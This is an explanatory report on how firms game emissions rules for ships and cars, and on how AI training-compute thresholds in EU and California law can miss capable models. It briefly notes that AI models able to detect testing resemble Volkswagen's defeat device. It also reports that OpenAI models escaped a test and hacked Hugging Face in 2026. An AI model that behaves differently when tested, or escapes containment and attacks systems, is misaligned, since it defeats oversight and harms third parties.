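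Extra sailing could be profitable only for a ship already below the limit, which would earn more surplus units by using more clean energy. The units would have to sell for more than the extra fuel cost, which seems unlikely for an empty voyage. The fuel standard is therefore harder than the CII to game by sailing farther, though it does little to discourage a ship with clean fuel from wasting it.

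The two rules also overlap. A biofuel blend improves a ship's CII even if the ship uses as much energy as before. The shipping institution RINA warned the IMO that this overlap could weaken the incentive to run ships efficiently, and CSC and EDF proposed measuring the CII in energy per tonne-mile. With that change, only the fuel standard would reward cleaner fuel, and owners could improve the CII only by saving energy or adding low-energy miles.

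UCL (2025), a university group that followed the talks, expected the framework as approved and the tighter CII together to cut shipping's total emissions by only about 10% from 2008 levels, while the IMO's strategy aims for at least 20%.

### The framework after December 2026

The framework is not in force. In October 2025, members postponed its adoption for a year, with the United States and Saudi Arabia leading the opposition. In December 2026 they again did not vote on it, but they agreed on an outline for a new legal text, under which the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would first have to comply in 2030.

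The outline replaces the two limits with one that would later split in two, but doesn't specify when it would split or how strict either new limit would be, according to Carbon Brief's *UPDATED* (2026). It also lets owners who miss the target invest in projects to decarbonise shipping instead of paying into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knows how this option is supposed to work. The investments could earn a return, so a company might profit from missing its target. Companies could also try to influence how much of their spending counts as decarbonisation.

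Talks on the new text resume in spring 2027, with a one-day committee session on 8 April. The adjourned adoption session could reconvene on 15 October 2027 if members agree, according to Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. The IMO's secretary-general called the outline "tangible progress" but acknowledged that it is not agreed text. Tonga warned that the outline merely postpones the main disputes to the next session.

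## Cars: gaming of fuel economy tests and weight classes

Researchers have had better data on cars than on ships. Outsiders can't see most ships' records, which is partly why no published study has identified a ship that sailed extra miles to improve its grade. For cars, researchers have compared official ratings with drivers' fuel purchases, before and after governments tied financial incentives to the ratings, and found large-scale gaming of the European fuel test. In Japan, carmakers made some cars heavier to qualify for a looser standard.

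### Preparing a car for the laboratory

Until 2017, a European car's official CO2 figure came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A professional driver took the car through a set sequence of speeds on rollers while instruments analysed the exhaust. The test also gave the car's fuel consumption, because burning a litre of petrol always produces about the same amount of CO2.

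For years, the EU used the CO2 figure mainly to inform buyers. In 2007 it announced that each carmaker's new cars would have to average no more than 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, with an adjustment for weight. The limit became fully binding in 2015. Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, studied how carmakers responded. Reynaert calculated that a company still at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have faced a fine of about €1,280 per car, when the average car cost about €22,250. Several countries also began to tax cars according to their official CO2 figures.

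The test rules let carmakers game the results in many ways. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how carmakers taped over the seams of the test car, removed its side mirrors and roof racks, and over-inflated its tyres. They could also tune the engine to the exact speeds and accelerations of the test. The rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars, so tricks like the tape were gaming rather than fraud. The laboratories that ran the tests were independent companies, but the carmakers paid them.

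The ICCT, a research group, tracked the gap between test and on-road emissions in a series of reports called *From Laboratory to Road*. A successor report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), found that new cars emitted on average 4% more CO2 on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 37% more in 2016. These figures are based on a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. Company cars are under-represented there, so the true gap was probably larger. An earlier ICCT estimate, reported in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, was 42%.

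A gap between test and road fuel use doesn't prove gaming, because some of it comes from misfit between the test and real driving. The NEDC left out air conditioning, for instance, so cars would have used more fuel on the road even if nobody had prepared them for the test. To find gaming, researchers had to explain why the gap grew.

### How much of the improvement reached the road

Reynaert and Sallee used a Dutch fuel card company's records of 66 million fuel stops by more than 250,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. Drivers entered their odometer reading whenever they filled up, so the researchers could compare each car's fuel use on the road with its rating. The gap between the two was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007. It then widened quickly, and 2014 models used over 50% more fuel than their ratings indicated. The researchers concluded that about 65% of the rated improvement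 since the policy began was false.

The timing is the best evidence that carmakers were responding to the policy. The same test had been in use for about a decade, but the gap between tested and on-road fuel consumption began to widen sharply when the results started to affect fines and taxes. It widened by similar amounts for all the carmakers. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically, but this would explain a growing gap only if their driving had become steadily less economical. The comparison is still between earlier and later cars, with no group of similar cars outside the policy.

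ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) similarly found from German drivers' records that official emissions from new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, while emissions on the road fell by 5.8%.

Carmakers could have met the limit honestly by selling smaller cars, cutting the prices of efficient ones or fitting better technology. Official emissions fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011, but downsizing can't explain the fall because the average car became slightly larger, heavier and more powerful. Reynaert estimated how quickly emissions were falling among cars of the same size, weight and power. The yearly improvement was about 2.4 percentage points faster after 2007 than before in the official ratings, but only about 0.7 points faster on the road. He therefore attributed 30% of the extra improvement to technology and 70% to gaming.

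The 70% applies to the speed-up after 2007, because ratings were already improving slowly before then. Reynaert also counts illegal test-detecting software as gaming, so an unknown part of the 70% may be what this report calls fraud. The financial crisis and new national taxes came at about the same time as the standard, which makes the standard's effect harder to isolate. Reynaert estimated that effect with a model of the car market, in which the standard reduced actual emissions by 5%, compared with the 18% the EU had aimed for.

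### Who gained from the gaming

Gaming may have left car buyers better off overall. Honest compliance would have forced carmakers to fit more expensive technology or steer customers towards cars they liked less. Gaming was cheaper, and in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations carmakers passed some of the savings on through lower prices. False ratings also led some buyers to choose the wrong car, but the benefit from lower prices was about ten times larger than that loss.

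These simulations cover only the buyers' own interests. Reynaert and Sallee valued the missing emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming each tonne of CO2 does $40 of damage. Their model also probably exaggerates how much gaming benefits buyers, because its honest carmakers can comply only by selling a different mix of cars. Reynaert used a model in which carmakers can also improve the cars, and still found that better enforcement would have cost buyers and carmakers more, but that the environmental benefits would have made the standard worthwhile overall.

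The effect of gaming on buyers depends on whether there is a standard. Without one, a carmaker that exaggerates a car's efficiency can charge more for it, and buyers lose. The standard also roughly tripled the profit a single carmaker could make by gaming while its competitors stayed honest.

### Japanese cars that gained weight

Japan sets fuel economy targets that fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the rules in force until 2008, the target was 13.0 kilometres per litre for a car weighing just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car weighing 1,520 kg. Adding 20 kg of equipment to a 1,500 kg car would therefore lower its target by 19%. Carmakers had to meet their targets on average across their sales, so an easier target for one model helped the company comply overall.

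Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for the effects of these notches in the weights of all car models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They counted the models in each 10 kg band and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the notches, to estimate how many models would have had each weight without the notches. There were 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted at 1,520 kg, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg.

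Ito and Sallee assumed that the extra models at each notch came from the weight class just below. On that basis, they estimated that carmakers had made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg. The increase may have been larger, since some cars could have moved up more than one class.

In 2009 the government introduced new weight classes, and the clusters moved to the new boundaries, which is hard to explain except as a response to the rule. Some of the delivery vans in the earlier example might really have become more efficient, but a car made heavier to qualify for an easier target will normally burn more fuel.

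Heavier cars are also more dangerous to other people in a collision. Ito and Sallee put the cost at about $1 billion a year, or roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars. This estimate, which they call back-of-the-envelope, assumes that the heavier models made up 10% of sales, although their data cover models rather than cars sold.

The EU's limit also depended on weight, but it rose smoothly, by 0.046 grams of CO2 per kilometre for each extra kilogram. The cars at Japan's 1,520 kg notch had gained an average of 115 kg. That much added weight would have raised the limit in Europe by about 5 grams, whereas crossing the notch in Japan was worth roughly 40 grams. The average weight of new European cars rose by only 0.7% between 2007 and 2011, which is consistent with the weaker incentive, although nobody knows what they would have weighed without the rule.

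Regulators use weight-based targets because a flat target is harder to meet for companies that make large cars. Germany, whose carmakers sell heavier cars, lobbied for targets that rose steeply with weight, while France and Italy wanted a flat target. Reynaert estimated that a flat target would have cut actual emissions by 11% instead of 5%.

A flat target can be fairer if companies that beat it are allowed to sell credits to those that miss it. In the published version of Ito and Sallee's study, weight-based targets cost twice as much as a flat target with credit trading but less than one without it, according to High (2018) in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*. Credit trading therefore serves the same purpose as weight classes without rewarding carmakers for adding weight.

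### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's cheating was illegal, so it was fraud rather than gaming. It mainly concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and not CO2. Its diesel cars contained software, known as a defeat device, that recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the exhaust-cleaning system fully during a test and turned it down on the road.

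In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagen diesels and drove them on American roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the laboratory test. After American regulators pressed for an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to lower emissions during tests. It said the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

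Tape and software call for different checks. An inspector can catch a specially prepared test car by buying an ordinary one and repeating the test, since the ordinary car has no tape on its doors. In CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), an ICCT researcher credits independent checks on cars in use with keeping the growth of the fuel consumption gap much smaller in the United States. But a defeat device can pass a laboratory test every time, and Volkswagen sold its diesels in the United States for years before anyone found it. To catch it, somebody had to measure the car when the software did not recognise a test. (AI models that can tell when they are being tested raise a similar problem.)

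### A new test and a fuel meter in every car

The EU began replacing the NEDC in September 2017 with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is closer to ordinary driving. At the same time it introduced road tests with portable equipment, which enforce limits on nitrogen oxides and particles but not on CO2. A later law requires national authorities to check official CO2 values on cars already in use, according to the European Commission.

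New cars have also had to carry fuel meters since 2021. The meters record all the fuel a car has burned and the distance it has travelled, and garages read them during servicing. Díaz and colleagues analysed the readings from about 8 million cars. The table shows how far emissions on the road exceeded the official values:

| Year of registration | Petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
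|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

For petrol and diesel cars, the new test has helped a lot. In the German website's figures, the gap fell from about 37% in 2016 to 11% or 12% in 2021 to 2023. It has been growing again, but slowly. The 2023 meter readings are less certain than the earlier ones because garages had read the meters of only about 13% of that year's cars.

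Patrick Plötz, a researcher at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute, welcomed a study of the meter readings after parts of the car industry had argued for years that there was too little data, according to the Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds*. But the readings do not count towards carmakers' targets, which still use the laboratory values. Díaz and colleagues estimate that new cars' average emissions fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023 according to the official values, but by 15% on the road. Nearly all of the real reduction came from battery-electric cars. Without them, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%.

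### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed electric share

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery runs down. The official rating combines emissions in the two modes, using an assumed share of electric driving called the utility factor:

rated CO2 = (electric share × CO2 in electric mode) + (engine share × CO2 in engine mode)

The assumed electric share has been far too high. It was about 84%, against 27% in practice, according to figures from the campaign group T&E reported in Particle.news' *Plug-In Hybrids Emit Nearly Five Times Official Levels, Major EU Study Finds*. A rough calculation shows the effect. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 had an average rating of 28 grams per kilometre. If they emitted nothing in electric mode and used the engine for 16% of the distance, they emitted 175 grams per kilometre in engine mode. Using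 the engine for 73% of the distance would raise their average to 128 grams, compared with the 138 grams that the meters recorded.

The remaining 10 grams could come from the electric mode itself. According to the Irish Examiner, plug-in hybrids burn fuel for almost a third of the distance they travel in electric mode, because their electric motors are too weak to work alone.

The European Environment Agency's *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans* (2026), published on 3 September, contains the latest official readings, which cover cars registered in 2024. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* analysed 220,000 of these cars and found that plug-in hybrids averaged 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with 24 in the test. From 2023 to 2024, their official emissions fell by 15% while their real emissions rose by 5%. On the road, they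 emitted only 14% less than conventional cars, which averaged 169 grams.

electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports an ICCT estimate that each year's new plug-in hybrids will emit about 20 million tonnes of uncounted CO₂ over their lifetimes, assuming each car travels 240,000 kilometres.

Most of this is misfit, because the formula doesn't match how people drive and carmakers don't need to prepare a special test car to benefit from it. It becomes gaming when a company sells plug-in hybrids to lower its official average, knowing that many customers will rarely charge them. Researchers can't distinguish that motive from ordinary demand using sales figures.

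The EU lowered the assumed electric share in 2025 and plans to lower it again in 2027. The 2024 readings predate the first correction, so they can't show its effect, but the ICCT's Peter Mock says the ratings are still inaccurate after it, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). In September 2026 carmakers were lobbying to cancel the second correction, and a preliminary draft in the European Parliament had proposed suspending future corrections.

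The European Commission also has to assess a wider correction, which would use the meter readings to adjust each carmaker's official performance from 2030. It would cover petrol and diesel cars too. But it is meant to stop the gap from growing, so carmakers could keep the benefit of the existing gap.

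## Training compute thresholds and how capable models fall below them

Researchers exposed the gaming of European car ratings by comparing them with the fuel that drivers bought. Outsiders can't check AI training this way, because most developers keep their training compute secret. But in December 2026, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that the company had trained most of its models that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less computation than California's threshold. The main cause seems to be that developers now get more capable models from the same amount of computation. There is no public evidence that any developer has stayed below a threshold on purpose.

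### Estimating training compute

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that the training process adjusts to make the model better at predicting text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses a parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. The usual estimate is therefore:

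training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, fall on either side of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Meta trained the largest, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It trained a smaller one, with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about 63% of the threshold.

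The formula includes only the parameters that a model uses for each token. Many recent models have many specialised parts and use only a few of them at a time. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the total would have been about 30 times higher and far above the EU's threshold.

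Developers can also estimate total training compute from their hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take 53,000 chip-weeks at that speed. In practice, chips run slower on average because they spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40% of full speed, a developer would need about 13,000 chips for ten weeks.

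Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure training compute. The two methods will rarely agree exactly, so a developer close to a threshold could game the rule by reporting the lower figure.

### The European and American rules

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can try to persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

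The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> when these duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission can change it. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so since, or has designated any model on other grounds.

Recital 111 of the Act defines training compute to include the computation for all methods meant to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data) and generating synthetic data. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

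President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in the United States. It required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

Since then, California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, also has a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature used the same compute threshold in the bill it passed in 2025.

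*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and government bodies can check these disclosures. If the threshold misses a capable model, the state therefore loses information about the model as well as control over it.

### Which computation the rules count

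Developers can make a model more capable in several ways that add little or nothing to its official total:

| Method | Counts in the EU? | Counts in California? | Usual problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Yes | Yes | Drift |
| Distillation from a larger model | Student's training only | Student's training only | Drift |
| Synthetic data | Yes | The law doesn't mention it | Misfit |
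| Enlarging a model partway through training | Yes | Yes | Drift |
| Fine-tuning by another company | Only above a third of the original | Apparently yes | Misfit |
| More computation at run time | No | No | Misfit and drift |

The last column assumes that the developer isn't using the method to stay below a threshold, which would be gaming.

When EU lawmakers drafted the Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 essay by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. Since nearly all the operations served the same purpose, it was reasonable to add them together. Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems step by step, adds much more ability per operation than pre-training.

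Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. It believes o1 is GPT-4o with additional reasoning training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on a mathematics test. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the computation used for GPT-4o's pre-training. However, o1 also does more computation while answering, so the extra training can't account for all of the improvement.

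DeepSeek's R1-Zero allows a cleaner comparison because the scores come from the same model at the beginning and end of its reasoning training. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%, and the training took about a fifth as much computation as pre-training the original model. If a developer used 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for pre-training, adding a fifth for reasoning training would bring the total to 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The model would be far better at mathematics but still below the EU's threshold.

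When developers train a model to reason, they often train a second model, called a reward model, to grade the first model's answers. This can involve generating and judging millions of answers, but Epoch AI reports that the rules don't count this computation.

### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to many possible next words, which contain more information than the correct word alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the computation used for the teacher.

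If a modern student model matched DistilBERT's results with a teacher trained on 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, its own training would take 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU's threshold. DistilBERT was a small model that performed fairly simple language tasks, so the reduction in compute may not be as large for newer models. But distillation is now common, and Meta, for example, distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

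Companies distil models mainly because small ones are faster and cheaper to run. If the same company trained the teacher, the teacher may exceed the threshold and bring the company to the regulator's attention. The gap in the rules matters more when a company trains its student on the answers of a competitor's model, because the company may then have no model above the threshold. New York's 2025 bill addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the student cost more than $5 million.

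Synthetic data is text that one model generates for training another. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. If a developer uses 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a quarter of it to generate synthetic data, the total exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> under a rule that includes this compute, as the EU's does. The total is only 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> under a rule that leaves it out, as Biden's order did.

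Even the EU's definition may be hard to apply. Moonshot used models to create practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to select and rewrite training data written by people. Doing more of this work before training begins makes it easier for them to dispute what counts toward the threshold.

### Reusing, enlarging and fine-tuning existing models

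*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could let developers avoid compute thresholds: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a model, and using more computation at run time.

Expanding a model partway through training saves computation. Suppose a developer wants a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training it at full size throughout takes 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer could instead train a model with 100 billion parameters on the first 5 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Adding another 100 billion parameters and training on the remaining 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The final model is the same size and has trained on the same amount of text, but the total is 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, below the EU's threshold.

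The enlarged model might not be quite as good as one trained at full size throughout. If it is as good, the developer has found a way to get the same ability with less compute. A stricter counting rule wouldn't raise the total, because the 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> already includes every operation.

Whether reusing an existing model keeps a developer below a compute threshold depends partly on how computation is counted. If the developer reports only the latest training run, the total omits most of the computation behind the model. The EU and California prevent developers from doing this with their own models by adding up the computation from all stages.

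Fine-tuning by another company is harder to regulate. According to Heim and Koessler, improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's ability by as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. Yet fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and the largest share they knew of for a language model was about 14%. Both figures are well below the one-third share at which the EU guidelines give the company doing the fine-tuning a provider's duties.

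A third of the training compute for the largest Llama 3.1 model is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A company could therefore use 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to improve the model, the same amount as the EU's threshold, without becoming a provider. Meta has duties for the original model, but it can't test every version that other companies make.

California considered a fixed limit instead. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as new if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. That limit was also far too high to catch ordinary fine-tuning. A low limit would catch more of the risky changes but would also impose duties on the many companies that adapt a model for customer service or translation.

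### Computation at run time

A model can become more capable without any additional training computation. It can often give a better answer if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts, and it can do more with tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes a general model a much stronger programming assistant by connecting it to tools and databases.

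Until recently, extra thinking usually helped only up to the amount a model had used per task during training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving well beyond that point. A user with a large budget may therefore elicit abilities that nobody saw during the model's training. Tillman warns that this makes it much harder to test for dangerous abilities before release.

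Adding run-time computation to the total would not solve the problem. A popular model may answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, which can over time take far more computation than training did, so the total would mostly reflect the model's popularity. A regulator could instead limit computation per task, but when anyone can download a model's parameters, the developer doesn't control how much computation users apply to each task.

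A developer could try to game a training compute threshold by training a smaller model and letting it think for longer. This would be expensive if the model had many users, because the developer would pay for the extra thinking on every use. It would make more sense for a model that a company uses only for a few valuable tasks, such as its own research.

### Why less compute usually means less ability

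Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent. If the design and training method stay the same, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model, which is usually also less dangerous. Carmakers could tape over the seams of a test car without making the cars they sold any worse, but an AI developer that cut compute to stay below a threshold would have a less capable model to sell.

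A developer that stays below a compute threshold gives up more performance the further above it had planned to go. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power of −0.05. With a tenth of the compute, the error would be about 12% higher. But if a developer had planned to use 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and stopped at 0.99 × 10<sup>25</sup> to stay below a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, the error would be only 0.5% higher.

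A developer that stopped just short of a threshold would therefore give up very little capability. Heim and Koessler's argument applies to large cuts in computation, but not to bunching just below the threshold. Bunching matters less here than it did for the Japanese cars in one way, because it doesn't make any model more dangerous. But the regulator would still lose oversight of models almost as capable as those just above the threshold.

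The argument also assumes that training methods stay the same, but they have been improving quickly. Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress, not circumvention, so it counts as drift in the terms used here. The law journal article cites an estimate that better methods have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations when Biden issued his order in October 2023 would have needed only a tenth as many, 10<sup>25</sup>, to reach the same ability by April 2026.

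Reasoning training has weakened the case for counting only pre-training compute toward regulatory thresholds. Heim and Koessler recommended that approach partly because fine-tuning used so little compute by comparison. In 2025, however, Epoch AI found that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total for leading models.

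Heim and Koessler also defend the threshold as a first filter, not a final judgment of how dangerous a model is. The regulator uses it to decide which models deserve attention, then relies on tests and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. The 2024 Transformer essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without such a filter, every new model would need expensive safety tests, which would hurt startups most.

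This is a good reason to tolerate a crude measure that sometimes catches harmless models, since the developer only has to run some tests it didn't need. It is a weaker reason to tolerate missing a dangerous model, because the second stage may then never happen.

### Claude models trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some had used considerably less. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said many recent improvements came from better algorithms, not just more computation.

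According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If it had covered only pre-training, the models' legal totals might still have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. It is less clear whether the figure includes synthetic data or the training of larger models from which Anthropic distilled smaller ones.

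"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If he is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a company and its largest models, but many of its other capable models fall outside the law.

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost a small part of what Anthropic spends on computing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If a developer achieved 40% of that rate and paid $2 an hour for each chip, the run would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Serving customers and running experiments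 presumably took much of the rest.

McCandlish's statement is strong evidence against 10<sup>26</sup> as a first filter, though not against compute thresholds in general. Heim and Koessler expected that regulators might have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. The essay in Transformer instead described a threshold that would rise slowly so that it covered only a handful of the largest developers. Anthropic described 10<sup>26</sup> as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup>. McCandlish said regulators should also consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research.

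He said that relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone had already left one serious incident outside the rules. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But the duty to report also depends on the kind of harm, so a lower compute threshold alone might not have brought the incident under the law.

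OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

One alternative to counting operations is to measure how well a model predicts text after pre-training. This would reflect better pre-training methods, because a more efficient developer would get a better score from the same computation. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the score misses the effect of reinforcement learning, an increasingly important source of ability.

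BackslashN worries that McCandlish's figures also weaken proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, since a secret project would need fewer chips. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require. He guesses that matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would take about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP even with the latest methods.

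### Looking for developers who stay below on purpose

Anthropic doesn't appear to be gaming the threshold. A company that had kept its models below 10<sup>26</sup> to avoid the rules would be unlikely to disclose that they were below it and ask for a lower threshold. McCandlish said that 10<sup>25</sup> might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. This is a guess, since Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures.

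Other developers could be staying below a threshold unnoticed. In the Japanese car data, researchers could count how many models weighed just enough to qualify for an easier target. For AI, they would need reliable training compute totals for many models, and outside estimates are too rough to reveal a cluster within 10% of a threshold. For example, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to pre-train, but considered a figure four times lower after McCandlish's statement.

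A regulator with access to developers' records could look for training runs that ended just below the threshold. It would also need the original plans, because developers stop training for other reasons, such as a limited budget or a release date. If a developer cut its planned compute from 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 0.99 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after a meeting with the legal department, that change would be much better evidence of an attempt to avoid the threshold than the final compute figure.

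### Ordinary models above 10<sup>25</sup>

A lower threshold covers more of the capable models, but also more ordinary ones. At the prices assumed above, 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost only about $14 million, which many startups can afford. The largest Llama 3.1 model used nearly four times that much computation in 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028.

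Training compute grows because chips get cheaper and companies spend more on training. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a fixed threshold will therefore catch more and more developers with modest resources. They also see a case for raising the threshold if regulators learn that models of a certain size pose little risk. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so it isn't obvious which way the threshold should move.

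In October 2026, this trade-off became a political dispute in the United States. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a draft federal bill that would treat models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as frontier models. He said Anthropic had written the bill. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

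Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. He said the proposed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs was about a hundredth of the 10<sup>27</sup> used for leading models, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In his view, the rules would burden smaller developers and so favour the best-funded laboratories.

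McCandlish published his figures four days later. If most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, those models used less than ten times the compute set by the proposed line, and the ones that used considerably less are even closer to it. Sacks could still be right about the largest models. His worry about small companies also doesn't depend on the exact ratio, because a startup that spends $14 million on training would have to comply either way.

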